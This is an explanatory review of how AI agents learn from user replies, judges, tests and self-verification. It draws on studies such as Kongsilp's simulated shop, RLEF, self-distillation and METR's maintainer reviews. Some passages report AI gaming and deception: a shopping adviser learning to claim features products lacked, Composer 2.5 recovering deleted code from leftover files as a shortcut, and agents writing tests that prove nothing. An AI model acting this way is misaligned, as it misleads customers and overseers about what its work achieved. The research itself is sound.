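A correction can be right for one conversation but wrong as a general habit. If a customer tells the refund agent "just give me the amount, no explanation", the next customer may still need to know why the shop refused a refund. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback they collected as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

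In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured this over-generalisation with 100 instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They put each instruction in the prompt of a small model, Mistral 7B, and told it to follow the instruction only where relevant. On a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the largest change), the model changed by 0.68 in the right direction on relevant requests, but also by 0.50 on requests where the instruction didn't apply. If a model applies a correction too widely when it is in the prompt, self-distillation can make that mistake permanent.

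They trained on both cases where the feedback applies and cases where it doesn't. One instruction was to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. GPT-4 wrote requests that fit, such as one for a basic queue in Python, and near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. Training favoured revised answers to the requests that fit and kept the original answers to near misses and unrelated requests. Unwanted change fell to 0.15, while the effect on relevant requests was 0.56. But these instructions included the situations they applied to, which users' complaints often leave out.

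Li and colleagues therefore compare each part of a reply with the original request. A part is a Fix if every fully correct answer would have to satisfy it, and a Spec if it is compatible with the request but a correct answer could do without it. Anything else, such as an unrelated question or a demand that conflicts with the request, is a Null. In real feedback, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. A second language model agreed with 83% to 85% of the sampled labels in each category.

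Only Fixes change the model's default behaviour. They do so through self-distillation, with an extra penalty for drifting from the model's original answers. Specs train a separate adapter, which takes the request and the draft answer as input and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a refinement. Nulls have no effect.

With this sorting, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 44.5 to 47.7 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4. Training on Fixes alone raised its AlpacaEval score to 47.0. When the researchers also trained the default behaviour on Specs, the model scored only 44.6 on AlpacaEval, losing nearly all of the gain. Their other model, Ministral 14B, did not show this pattern. It scored 63.8 before training, 64.3 with Fixes alone and 64.6 with both. The case for keeping Specs out of a model's defaults is therefore plausible but rests largely on one small model.

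Even when corrections are stored as notes, the model must decide when a note is relevant. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring a user's personal details into answers where they don't belong. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61%, and the more elaborate memory systems tended to do worse than simple retrieval of past text. *PairPref* (2026) tests the same judgement by keeping a user's preference and request fixed and changing only the situation.

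Sorting the refund agent's feedback correctly also requires knowing the shop's rules. A customer might write "you should have sent it to my Mastercard" when the shop's policy doesn't allow that. If the policy is part of the original task, the demand conflicts with the task and counts as a Null. Without the policy, the message could be mistaken for a Fix and teach the agent to break the rule for everyone.

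## When users are polite about failures or cannot see the result

A user's reply is useful for training only if it reflects how the work turned out. Some customers who get nothing from the refund agent will thank it for trying and leave. Others will thank it for a refund that went to the wrong card, because they haven't yet seen where the money went. If the shop counts both messages as approval, it will train the agent on failures labeled as successes.

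*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what such lessons do to a model over time. It ran 127 simulations, each covering two weeks to a year, in which a small language model worked by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Most earlier experiments with this kind of training covered only a few rounds, too few to show whether a judge's small errors build up.

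### The daily cycle and the judges

Kongsilp used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to the attempts. A judge then picks which attempts become lessons. At night, training updates a LoRA adapter so that the model imitates those lessons and recent ones from earlier nights. The model starts the next day with the updated adapter. Regular exams test the model on tasks it never trains on.

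Four of the five experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop, cut down to 1,000 products. The model reads a request and has 15 steps to search for a product and buy it. A program scores the purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. The simulated shopper knows what the model bought. The fifth experiment used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which has airline and phone-service customers as well as shoppers. These simulated customers see only the conversation, not the database that decides success.

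The first experiment compared four judges on WebShop. The table shows the average exam score, out of 100, after 14 days.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Praise from the user, identified without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus what the user wrote | 23 |
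| No judge and no training | None | 14 |

The models that judged their own work did well at first. Those that didn't see the user's words reached 55 by day 7, close to the 62 of models judged by the true outcome, and then declined. Five models that did see the user's words when judging themselves peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 after a full year. A model judged by the true outcome still scored 61 on day 365. Kongsilp also tried three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning, but the scores still fell.

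The comparison is slightly uneven because the model got a second try when any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt. Successful retries produced preference pairs for extra training, so some of the decline may come from that training rather than from bad judgement.

Training on WebShop also mostly taught the model a very simple skill, which was to press "Buy Now". Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks with the true outcome as feedback, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. A few examples can teach a habit like that and a few bad ones can undo it, but this may not be true of subtler skills.

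### Polite give-ups

Kongsilp's alternative to self-judging was a separate model that classifies the user's reaction as yes, no or unclear. Its input includes the request, what the user wrote and what the user did next, but not the agent's work. Unclear reactions provide no training signal. The separate model's weights stay frozen, so the learning model can't change how it is judged.

An early version worked fairly well with shoppers who reacted plainly, using one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. Kongsilp then introduced shoppers who behave more like people, complaining politely, settling for something they don't much like, or moving on without comment. One of them wanted men's loafers in size 6.5, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader, which was lenient, gave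 this the top score with 92% confidence.

Three of the five lives with the lenient reader learned from one to three such give-ups on the first night. Their scores dropped to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

A stricter reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Kongsilp tested both readers on 2,622 recorded reactions. The lenient reader counted 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 1.0% for the strict one. The strict reader also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. The test somewhat favours the strict reader, because the guide used to label its training data included an example almost identical to the loafers message.

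With the strict reader, four of the five lives scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of the true-outcome lives. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four later fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. By then the strict reader did no better than self-judging.

Kongsilp leaves the cause open. A shortage of lessons is the obvious explanation, since the strict reader accepted about two a day while the true-outcome judge accepted 20 or 21. But lives with the early reader had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Kongsilp proposes testing the explanation by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

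Dissatisfaction is also hard to detect in what real users write. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to identify users who had reported being dissatisfied from their messages alone. Their best models for English scored about 15 points above guessing, on a measure where guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The 32-billion-weight model that labelled training data for Kongsilp's readers mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic messages for approval, even though it had written them itself.

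### How many accepted lessons are failures

A judge that is usually right can still accept a lot of failures if the model fails often. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. It accepts 27 successes and 21 failures, so 21 of the 48 lessons, or 44%, are failures. In general,

share of failures = (1 − s)f / [sa + (1 − s)f],

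where s is the agent's success rate, a is the fraction of successes that the judge accepts, and f is the fraction of failures that it accepts. The table keeps a at 90%.

| Agent's success rate | Failures among lessons if f = 30% | If f = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 23% |
| 30% | 44% | 7% |
| 60% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.4% |

The same judge is therefore much safer with a capable agent than with a weak one. The formula also implies that a decline can reinforce itself, because an agent that gets worse produces more failures for the judge to mistakenly accept.

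The agent may still improve even if 44% of its lessons are failures. The other 56% are successes, compared with 30% of its ordinary attempts, so imitating the lessons should help at first. Reinforcement learning can also tolerate such errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, in a simplified case with only right and wrong answers, the model improves if the judge accepts successes more often than failures and gets worse if the reverse is true. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learning to write code reached a best average test score of 0.905 when the judge wrongly rejected 5% of good programs and wrongly accepted 30% of bad ones. With both error rates at 5%, the score was 0.892. Those errors were random, though, whereas a polite customer repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. Kongsilp's method also relies mainly on imitation, which copies whatever the judge accepts,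 while reinforcement learning makes rejected attempts less likely.

In Kongsilp's experiments, lives with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam. Across 97 two-week lives on WebShop, the rank correlation between the two was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the lives by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score. The correlation was −0.61 without the lives judged by the true outcome, which had no failures among their lessons.

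Some of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures for the judge to accept. The first night is better evidence because all the lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. None of the other 13 ended that low. Each life had at most six lessons on its first night, so one failure could make up most of the training.

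### When the customer doesn't know

The customers in τ²-bench exposed a different fault. One asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it in French and added, "That is all I needed." The strict reader gave this the top score with 99% confidence. It had understood the customer correctly, but the failed attempt still became a training example.

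In this experiment, 80% of the conversations that the strict reader accepted were failures. With the 1.7-billion-weight model, the three lives judged by this reader fell from solving 23% of exam tasks to 4% in 30 days. Lives judged by the true outcome also got worse, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, which the small models found easier, and they lost skill on other tasks. Airline tasks give the clearest comparison because both groups practised them. On those tasks, the true-outcome lives all ended at 35%, while the strict-reader lives averaged 2%.

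The problem was visible before any training, in a set of 292 conversations. The strict reader saw approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, a useful difference. In the airline tasks, it saw approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. One likely reason is that the right answer to an airline request is sometimes a refusal, and few customers respond to a refusal with approval. These percentages rest on only 34 approvals in all. But if the airline pattern held, reinforcement learning, too, would make the agent worse, according to the condition in *Rate or Fate?*, and training on more data would reinforce the wrong behavior.

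The loafers message was a misread verdict, because the shopper knew that the attempt had failed and the reader mistook courtesy for approval. The flight customer gave an uninformed verdict, because the customer believed that the task was done. Better reading can correct a misread verdict, since the reaction contains at least some sign of what the user thinks, but it can't correct an uninformed one. If customers write the same thanks after a success and after a hidden failure, a reader can't tell from their words which one happened.

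People reading the conversations have the same problem. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations from τ²-bench without being told the outcomes. Of the conversations they considered satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. A language model that also saw the agent's actions and the customer's goal did much better on a larger set: 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% overall.

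Some of these failures may not be failures from the customer's point of view. τ-bench accepts only one final database state and, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, also requires certain text in the agent's replies. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in the original benchmark. The players judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failed to be successful. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the strict check, though players who can't see the database may also be wrong. Kongsilp's 80% figure depends on a similar check.

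Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated customers were too polite. GPT-4o used polite language in 49% of its messages when it played the customer, compared with 15% for human players. Real customers may therefore give misleading thanks less often than Kongsilp's simulated ones. Kongsilp's single-author study also used very small models, with three to five lives in most comparisons. Larger models would probably fail less often and judge themselves better, but they couldn't recover facts that a customer never had.

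### Safer lessons for the refund agent

An AI agent that handles refunds will encounter both problems. A customer whose kettle arrived cracked may write "never mind, thanks anyway" after the agent wrongly refuses a refund. Another may thank the agent for a $40 refund, unaware that it went to the wrong card.

Some companies already count such endings as successes. Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. If the customer replies "Ok thanks", Intercom counts the resolution as confirmed. If the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, Intercom assumes a resolution, even if the customer was frustrated. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. Intercom uses this rule for billing, not training, but Fin's website describes plans for a version that learns from every successful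 resolution. If those included assumed resolutions, Fin would learn from some conversations as successes when the customer had given up.

The simplest way to avoid misreading users' verdicts is to abstain when they are unclear. The desk would ignore "thanks anyway" and learn only from a clear statement that the problem is solved. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which labels programmers' reactions to AI answers, has a "Cannot Judge" category for unclear cases, though it still counts a simple "thanks!" as satisfaction. Abstaining yields fewer lessons, as Kongsilp's strict reader showed. It also doesn't help when a customer is sincerely pleased with a failed refund, because that reaction is clear.

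In those cases, the shop can have a program check the amount and the card against its order records and refund policy before accepting a lesson. Suppose this check catches 80% of failures, wrongly blocks 5% of successes, and makes its mistakes independently of the customer. In the example with 27 accepted successes and 21 accepted failures, about 26 successes and 4 failures would remain, and the share of failures would drop from 44% to 14%. The check would still miss errors that leave no trace in the records, such as a wrong guess about the cracked kettle.

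The shop can also ask the customer again once the money should have arrived. In Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users rated agents that carried out tasks on copies of real websites. After the agent reported back, the users believed that 56% of 800 failed attempts had succeeded. After they saw what had changed on the site, that fell to 27%. Some of those later judgments may be fair, since the benchmark also counts an attempt as failed when the agent stops at the user's request.

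Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping adviser on later ratings of this kind. Training on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the chat raised their satisfaction but led to worse purchases, partly because the adviser learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on ratings they gave after learning how the purchase had turned out improved both their satisfaction and the quality of their purchases.

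At the refund desk, asking the customer later would reveal that the $40 went to the wrong card, provided the customer answers. It wouldn't reveal that a Mastercard refund broke the shop's policy, because that customer would be just as pleased a week later.

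## Test results, error messages and tool outputs in software work

Few other kinds of work provide as much good feedback as programming. A program that divides by zero crashes whatever its user says about it, whereas a customer may thank the refund agent for money that never arrives. Programmers also have many tools for finding out what went wrong. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A type checker finds mismatches such as text where a number should be. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and logs record what a running program did. Most of these tools respond within seconds, cost very little to run and show roughly where the fault is.

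### From a syntax error to a production incident

Suppose the shop's refund software crashes on orders that contain only free samples, because it divides by the order's total, which is zero. The shop asks a coding agent to fix the crash. The table shows the signals that could follow, in order, with rough guesses at their delays in a mid-sized company.

| Signal | Usual delay | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
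| Syntax error | Under a second | The code isn't valid; perhaps a bracket is missing |
| Type error | Seconds | One part of the program passes another the wrong kind of value |
| Runtime error | Seconds | The program still crashes on some input |
| Failure of a new test | Seconds to minutes | The program runs but calculates the wrong refund for free samples |
| Failure of an old test | Minutes | The fix has broken something that used to work |
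| Code review | Hours to days | A colleague or an AI reviewer objects to the approach, the style or a missing test |
| Merge or rejection | Hours to days | Someone accepts the change into the main version of the software, or refuses it |
| Revert or follow-up fix | Days to weeks | Someone found the change harmful enough to undo, or incomplete |
| Production incident | Days to months | Real customers got the wrong refund or none |

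The early signals are available for every change and usually point to a line of code. The later ones better measure what the shop wants, which is correct refunds, but they are rarer and harder to trace. By the time customers complain, the software may contain several hundred newer changes, any of which could be the cause.

Researchers usually grade coding agents with tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, gives the agent the code as it was before the fix and a description of the problem. According to Epoch AI, a program then checks the agent's change by running tests that should start passing and tests that should keep passing. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI says one common flaw is that tests written for one particular change can reject a different solution that works equally well.

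### Fixing the code, keeping a note or changing the weights

An error message can help an agent in three ways. When the refund program crashes with "division by zero", the agent can add a check for zero and run the program again. It can also note for later sessions that orders of free samples have a total of zero. Or the company can train the model on the failure, so that it learns to check for zero in projects it has never seen.

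Models haven't always been good at using test results to correct their own programs. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, gave GPT-4o three tries at programming competition problems. It solved 25.3% when it made the three tries independently and 24.3% when it could see its earlier programs and their test results. Current models are much stronger, but small ones can still have this weakness. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, found that a model with 4 billion weights did better when it started afresh than when it retried with its failed change and the test output, until they trained it to use both.

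Notes work well for facts about a single project, but less well for skill with a tool. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the exact behaviour of some tools is very hard to describe briefly to a model, but training can teach it the best way to use them. He thinks Composer, Cursor's coding agent, would do the right thing even without a prompt. His point about tools such as code search resembles Patel's argument about the saxophone.

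### Reinforcement learning from execution feedback

Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama models to make better use of test results. The model wrote a program, which ran on a public set of tests. If any test failed, the model received the results and any error message and tried again, up to three tries in all. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every test in both the public set and a private set, and −1 if it failed any. A reply without valid code also received a penalty of 0.2. Because the private tests stayed hidden, the model couldn't earn the reward by copying expected answers from the feedback.

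The training set had about 12,700 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of 165 new problems that each model solved with three tries.

| Model | Three independent tries | Three tries with test results in view |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

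Most of the improvement came from using the feedback. Before training, seeing the test results added about one point to the larger model's score; afterwards it added almost ten. Training even made the smaller model worse at independent tries. When Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models test results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer of their errors, so they must have been using the results and not just trying something different each time.

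The gain was smaller when the models had many more tries. When the larger model could generate 100 answers and submit ten of them, training raised its score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suspect that training had made its answers less varied.

### Training on the error message itself

Gehring and colleagues' models received error messages while they worked, but the reward still depended only on whether the code passed or failed. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used the messages themselves as a training signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* later adapted this method to users' replies, including error reports from people who had run the model's code.

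They compared self-distillation with GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem. In their version of GRPO, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage:

A = reward of this attempt − average reward of all attempts at the problem.

If two of eight attempts succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75. Every token in a failed attempt gets −0.25, even those in correct lines. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

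Self-distillation computes an advantage for each token with the same formula it uses for users' replies, but with the feedback from running the program in place of the reply. The feedback might be a "division by zero" message with the line number and the input that caused the crash. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the model also receives that program. The calculation covers the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so training can lower the probability of the token the model wrote and also raise the probability of one it should have written.

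Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers scored the model on the same problems it had practised on, although it had seen only half of the tests, so the result is better evidence of fast learning on familiar problems than of skill on new ones.

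A further experiment compared different kinds of feedback.

| What the model saw when it rescored a failed attempt | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| One of its own successful attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Training with error messages and test results alone did no better than GRPO, though the GRPO run was slightly longer. This feedback helped most when combined with a working program for the same problem, which a model can get only if it attempts the problem several times. Adding the failed attempt reduced the score because it made the model stick too closely to what it had already written.

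Error messages alone were more useful on problems that the model almost never solved. For nine such problems, Hübotter and colleagues compared three ways of using 2,750 attempts. Repeated independent attempts found a solution 41.5% of the time. Keeping the feedback in the model's prompt lowered this to 35.6%, perhaps because the prompt filled up after about a thousand attempts and the oldest feedback dropped out. Self-distillation, which trained the feedback into the model's weights along the way, succeeded 53.2% of the time. GRPO could not have started learning before the first success. Nine problems is a small sample, though, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of the three methods solved.

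Stronger models benefited more from self-distillation. Its advantage over GRPO grew with size among Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion weights, and an older model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO.

Cursor has used a similar technique on a much larger commercial model. Its post *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets the message "Tool not found" and then carries on successfully. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, listing the available tools, and trains the model to act at that point without the hint as it would with it. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication, but the post includes no measurement of how much they improved the model.

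### Many attempts from one starting point

This kind of training depends on tasks that a system can reset and try many times from the same starting point. Software is easy to reset because the system can make an exact copy of a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. The training system puts a copy on an isolated virtual machine, where a bad attempt harms nobody. It lets the agent change files and run commands, tests the result and then deletes the machine.

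In the AI Engineer talk *Building Cursor Composer*, Lee Robinson describes a fleet of hundreds of thousands of these machines. In one attempt, the model may read a file and edit it straight away, while in another it searches the code first. The system scores both attempts and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better one. Early versions of Composer made too many unnecessary edits, but with more training the model increasingly searched and read before changing anything. It also trained with the same search tool it would have in the product. On questions about a codebase, it later scored 23.5% higher with this tool than without it.

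Liufu and colleagues used resets to teach a model to recover from failure. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, drawn from a set of 4,518. After each failure, the system restored the repository, showed the model its failed change and the test output, and let it try once more. The two attempts were rewarded separately. If both had received a reward of 1 when the second succeeded, training would have reinforced the faulty first change.

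On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 41.7% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 38.9% after ordinary GRPO. With a second attempt after each failure, it solved 52.8%, compared with 48.5%. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, since this training included more attempts per step. The second attempts also relied on results from the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer fixing a new bug seldom has such tests in advance.

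Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of high-quality tasks, but these are scarce even in software, according to *Socratic-SWE* (2026). Cursor makes some by having an agent delete a feature from a working program while leaving the rest intact. The model in training must rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests determine the reward. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. Composer 2.5 sometimes found shortcuts, such as recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover file.

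The refund agent can't practise on live customers in this way. If it wrongly tells a customer that the cracked kettle doesn't qualify for a refund, it can't go back to the start of the conversation and try seven other replies on the same person.

### What passing tests leave out

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgement. *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written for the original human solutions in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one didn't fully do what the task required. The researchers estimated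 that fixing a passing change would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had needed for a whole task.

For its follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved 68% of the 47 human-written changes they also reviewed, all of which the projects had accepted years before. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI models' approval rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem.

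The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and more recent ones may do better. The agents also couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. But an agent rewarded only for passing tests gets full reward for changes that a maintainer would refuse, so training doesn't teach it to improve them. To address this, Cursor rewarded Composer for brief and elegant code as well as for success, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

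Using the maintainers' decisions as the reward would introduce a different kind of error, because an agent would sometimes lose its reward for good work. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. However, they had to review without their usual automatic checks, which may have made their decisions less consistent.

Tests are even less reliable when the agent chooses or writes them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a Qwen model had passed a test of its own choosing. Even when the model had run the most relevant of the project's tests, 28% of its changes failed hidden tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' changes meant to speed up software. Only one in nine included a performance test. In most of the accepted changes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old code, so passing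 them was no evidence that the change had worked.

### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

Signals that arrive after code is merged, such as reverts, may reveal faults that tests and reviewers missed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked for the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes) per engineer to double within a year. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to AI, by a cautious estimate. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly.

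Adjusted for other influences, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because frequent, obvious failures would have forced the company to undo a larger share of its changes. It doesn't show that each change was as good as before.

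Programmers also often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were simply busier. The comparison doesn't count repairs by other people.

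A revert also requires someone to notice the fault. If the fix for free samples refunds the wrong amount, nobody will undo it until a customer or an accountant spots the error. He et al. acknowledge that both revert rates and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

Reverts would make a weak reward for training. If a company reverts 2% of its changes, a reward for avoiding reverts gives the other 98% the same score, whether they were excellent or barely adequate. A revert is more useful as a lesson, especially if the programmer explains what went wrong.

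At this company, the signals from reviewers weakened as output grew. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A merge therefore became a weaker signal, and a smaller share of changes received the detailed criticism that a model could learn most from. Criticism was also slow to arrive. At the worst point in 2025, a tenth of the changes that received written comments took more than about 114 hours to go from first draft to merge.

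Human review is also inconsistent in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI-related projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show such signs, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

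### Similar checks for other office work

A program can check parts of many office jobs. It can confirm that a company's accounts balance and match the bank statement, that an invoice agrees with the order and the delivery note, or that every cross-reference in a contract points to an existing clause. Like software tests, these checks would run quickly, use little computing power, and show which item was wrong.

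Such checks would also miss much of what matters. A contract can have perfect cross-references and still expose the client to a ruinous claim. METR cites documentation as work that is hard to grade automatically, because no simple test can determine whether an explanation is clear. Reports, advice and negotiation are even harder to grade this way. The checks also cost money to write. Software companies already have large collections of tests, which programmers wrote to protect their own work, but a legal or marketing department would usually have to start from nothing. The expense makes most sense for high-volume, recurring work, such as invoices and insurance claims.

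Companies could also make some of this work replayable. A shop with 10,000 closed refund cases could restore its records to their state when each request arrived, let the agent attempt each case eight times, and compare its decisions with the staff's. This would work best when the file already contained everything needed for a decision. Like an overly strict software test, the comparison would mark down different but equally reasonable decisions. The agent would also learn any mistakes the staff had made.

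Many refund cases depend on what the customer says next. If the agent asks for a photo of the kettle and the original employee didn't, the old file contains no reply. The shop would then need a simulated customer, and Cursor warns that simulated users unavoidably introduce errors. Practice on old cases would therefore work better for invoice checking than for complaints.

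## The model's own judgement of its work

Much office work has no automatic test, but a model can always reread its own work and judge whether it succeeded. This self-verification takes only computing time and can cover every attempt. However, the same weights produce both the work and the judgement, so the judgement may add no information. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, models that judged their own purchases improved for about a week and then got worse.

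### When a second look helps

Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. The refund agent may struggle to work out which of several overlapping policies covers an order, but easily confirm that the refunds for three items add up to the total.

A judge can also use information that wasn't available when the agent acted, such as the payment record showing which card received the money. And it can compare several attempts at the same task. If 25 of 32 attempts arrive at the same refund and seven don't, the judge can use that split, which isn't visible from any single attempt.

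Without any of these advantages, a model's review of its own work can make the work worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports that when GPT-4 looked for mistakes in its answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, because it replaced more right answers with wrong ones than it corrected. Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

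Training has since made models better at correcting their own work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a Gemini model whose second attempts at competition problems had been 11 percentage points less accurate than its first. After training, its second attempts were 4 points more accurate than its first. The rewards were based on known correct answers, so the model needed outside feedback during training to learn to correct itself alone.

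*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even the most powerful models often can't reliably check their own output, and that training a model to give better answers didn't make it better at judging them. Training it to judge answers did improve the answers it gave, on several benchmarks about as much as ordinary training did. This is encouraging for subjects where someone knows which verdicts are right.

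### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's verdicts are worth. The model answers a question many times, scores each answer and keeps those with good scores. The generation–verification gap is then

gap = average quality of the kept answers − average quality of all answers.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap depends on the same s, a and f as the share of failures among accepted lessons: the agent's success rate and the fractions of successes and failures that the judge accepts. A little algebra gives

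gap = s(1 − s)(a − f) / [sa + (1 − s)f].

With the earlier figures for the refund agent (s = 30%, a = 90%, f = 30%), the share of right answers rises from 30% to 56%, a gap of 26 points. If the judge accepted 60% of both successes and failures, the share would stay at 30%.

Training on the kept answers moves the model towards

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × weight from the judge.

If right and wrong answers get the same weight on average, right answers are as common under P_new as before. The model may become wordier or more polite if the judge favours that, but not more accurate. The gap is also zero when s is 0 or 1, because the judge can't improve accuracy by choosing among attempts that are all wrong or all right. When f is larger than a, the gap is negative and training makes the model worse. Song and colleagues show that one round of training improves the model by at least the gap,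 minus any error in copying the kept answers.

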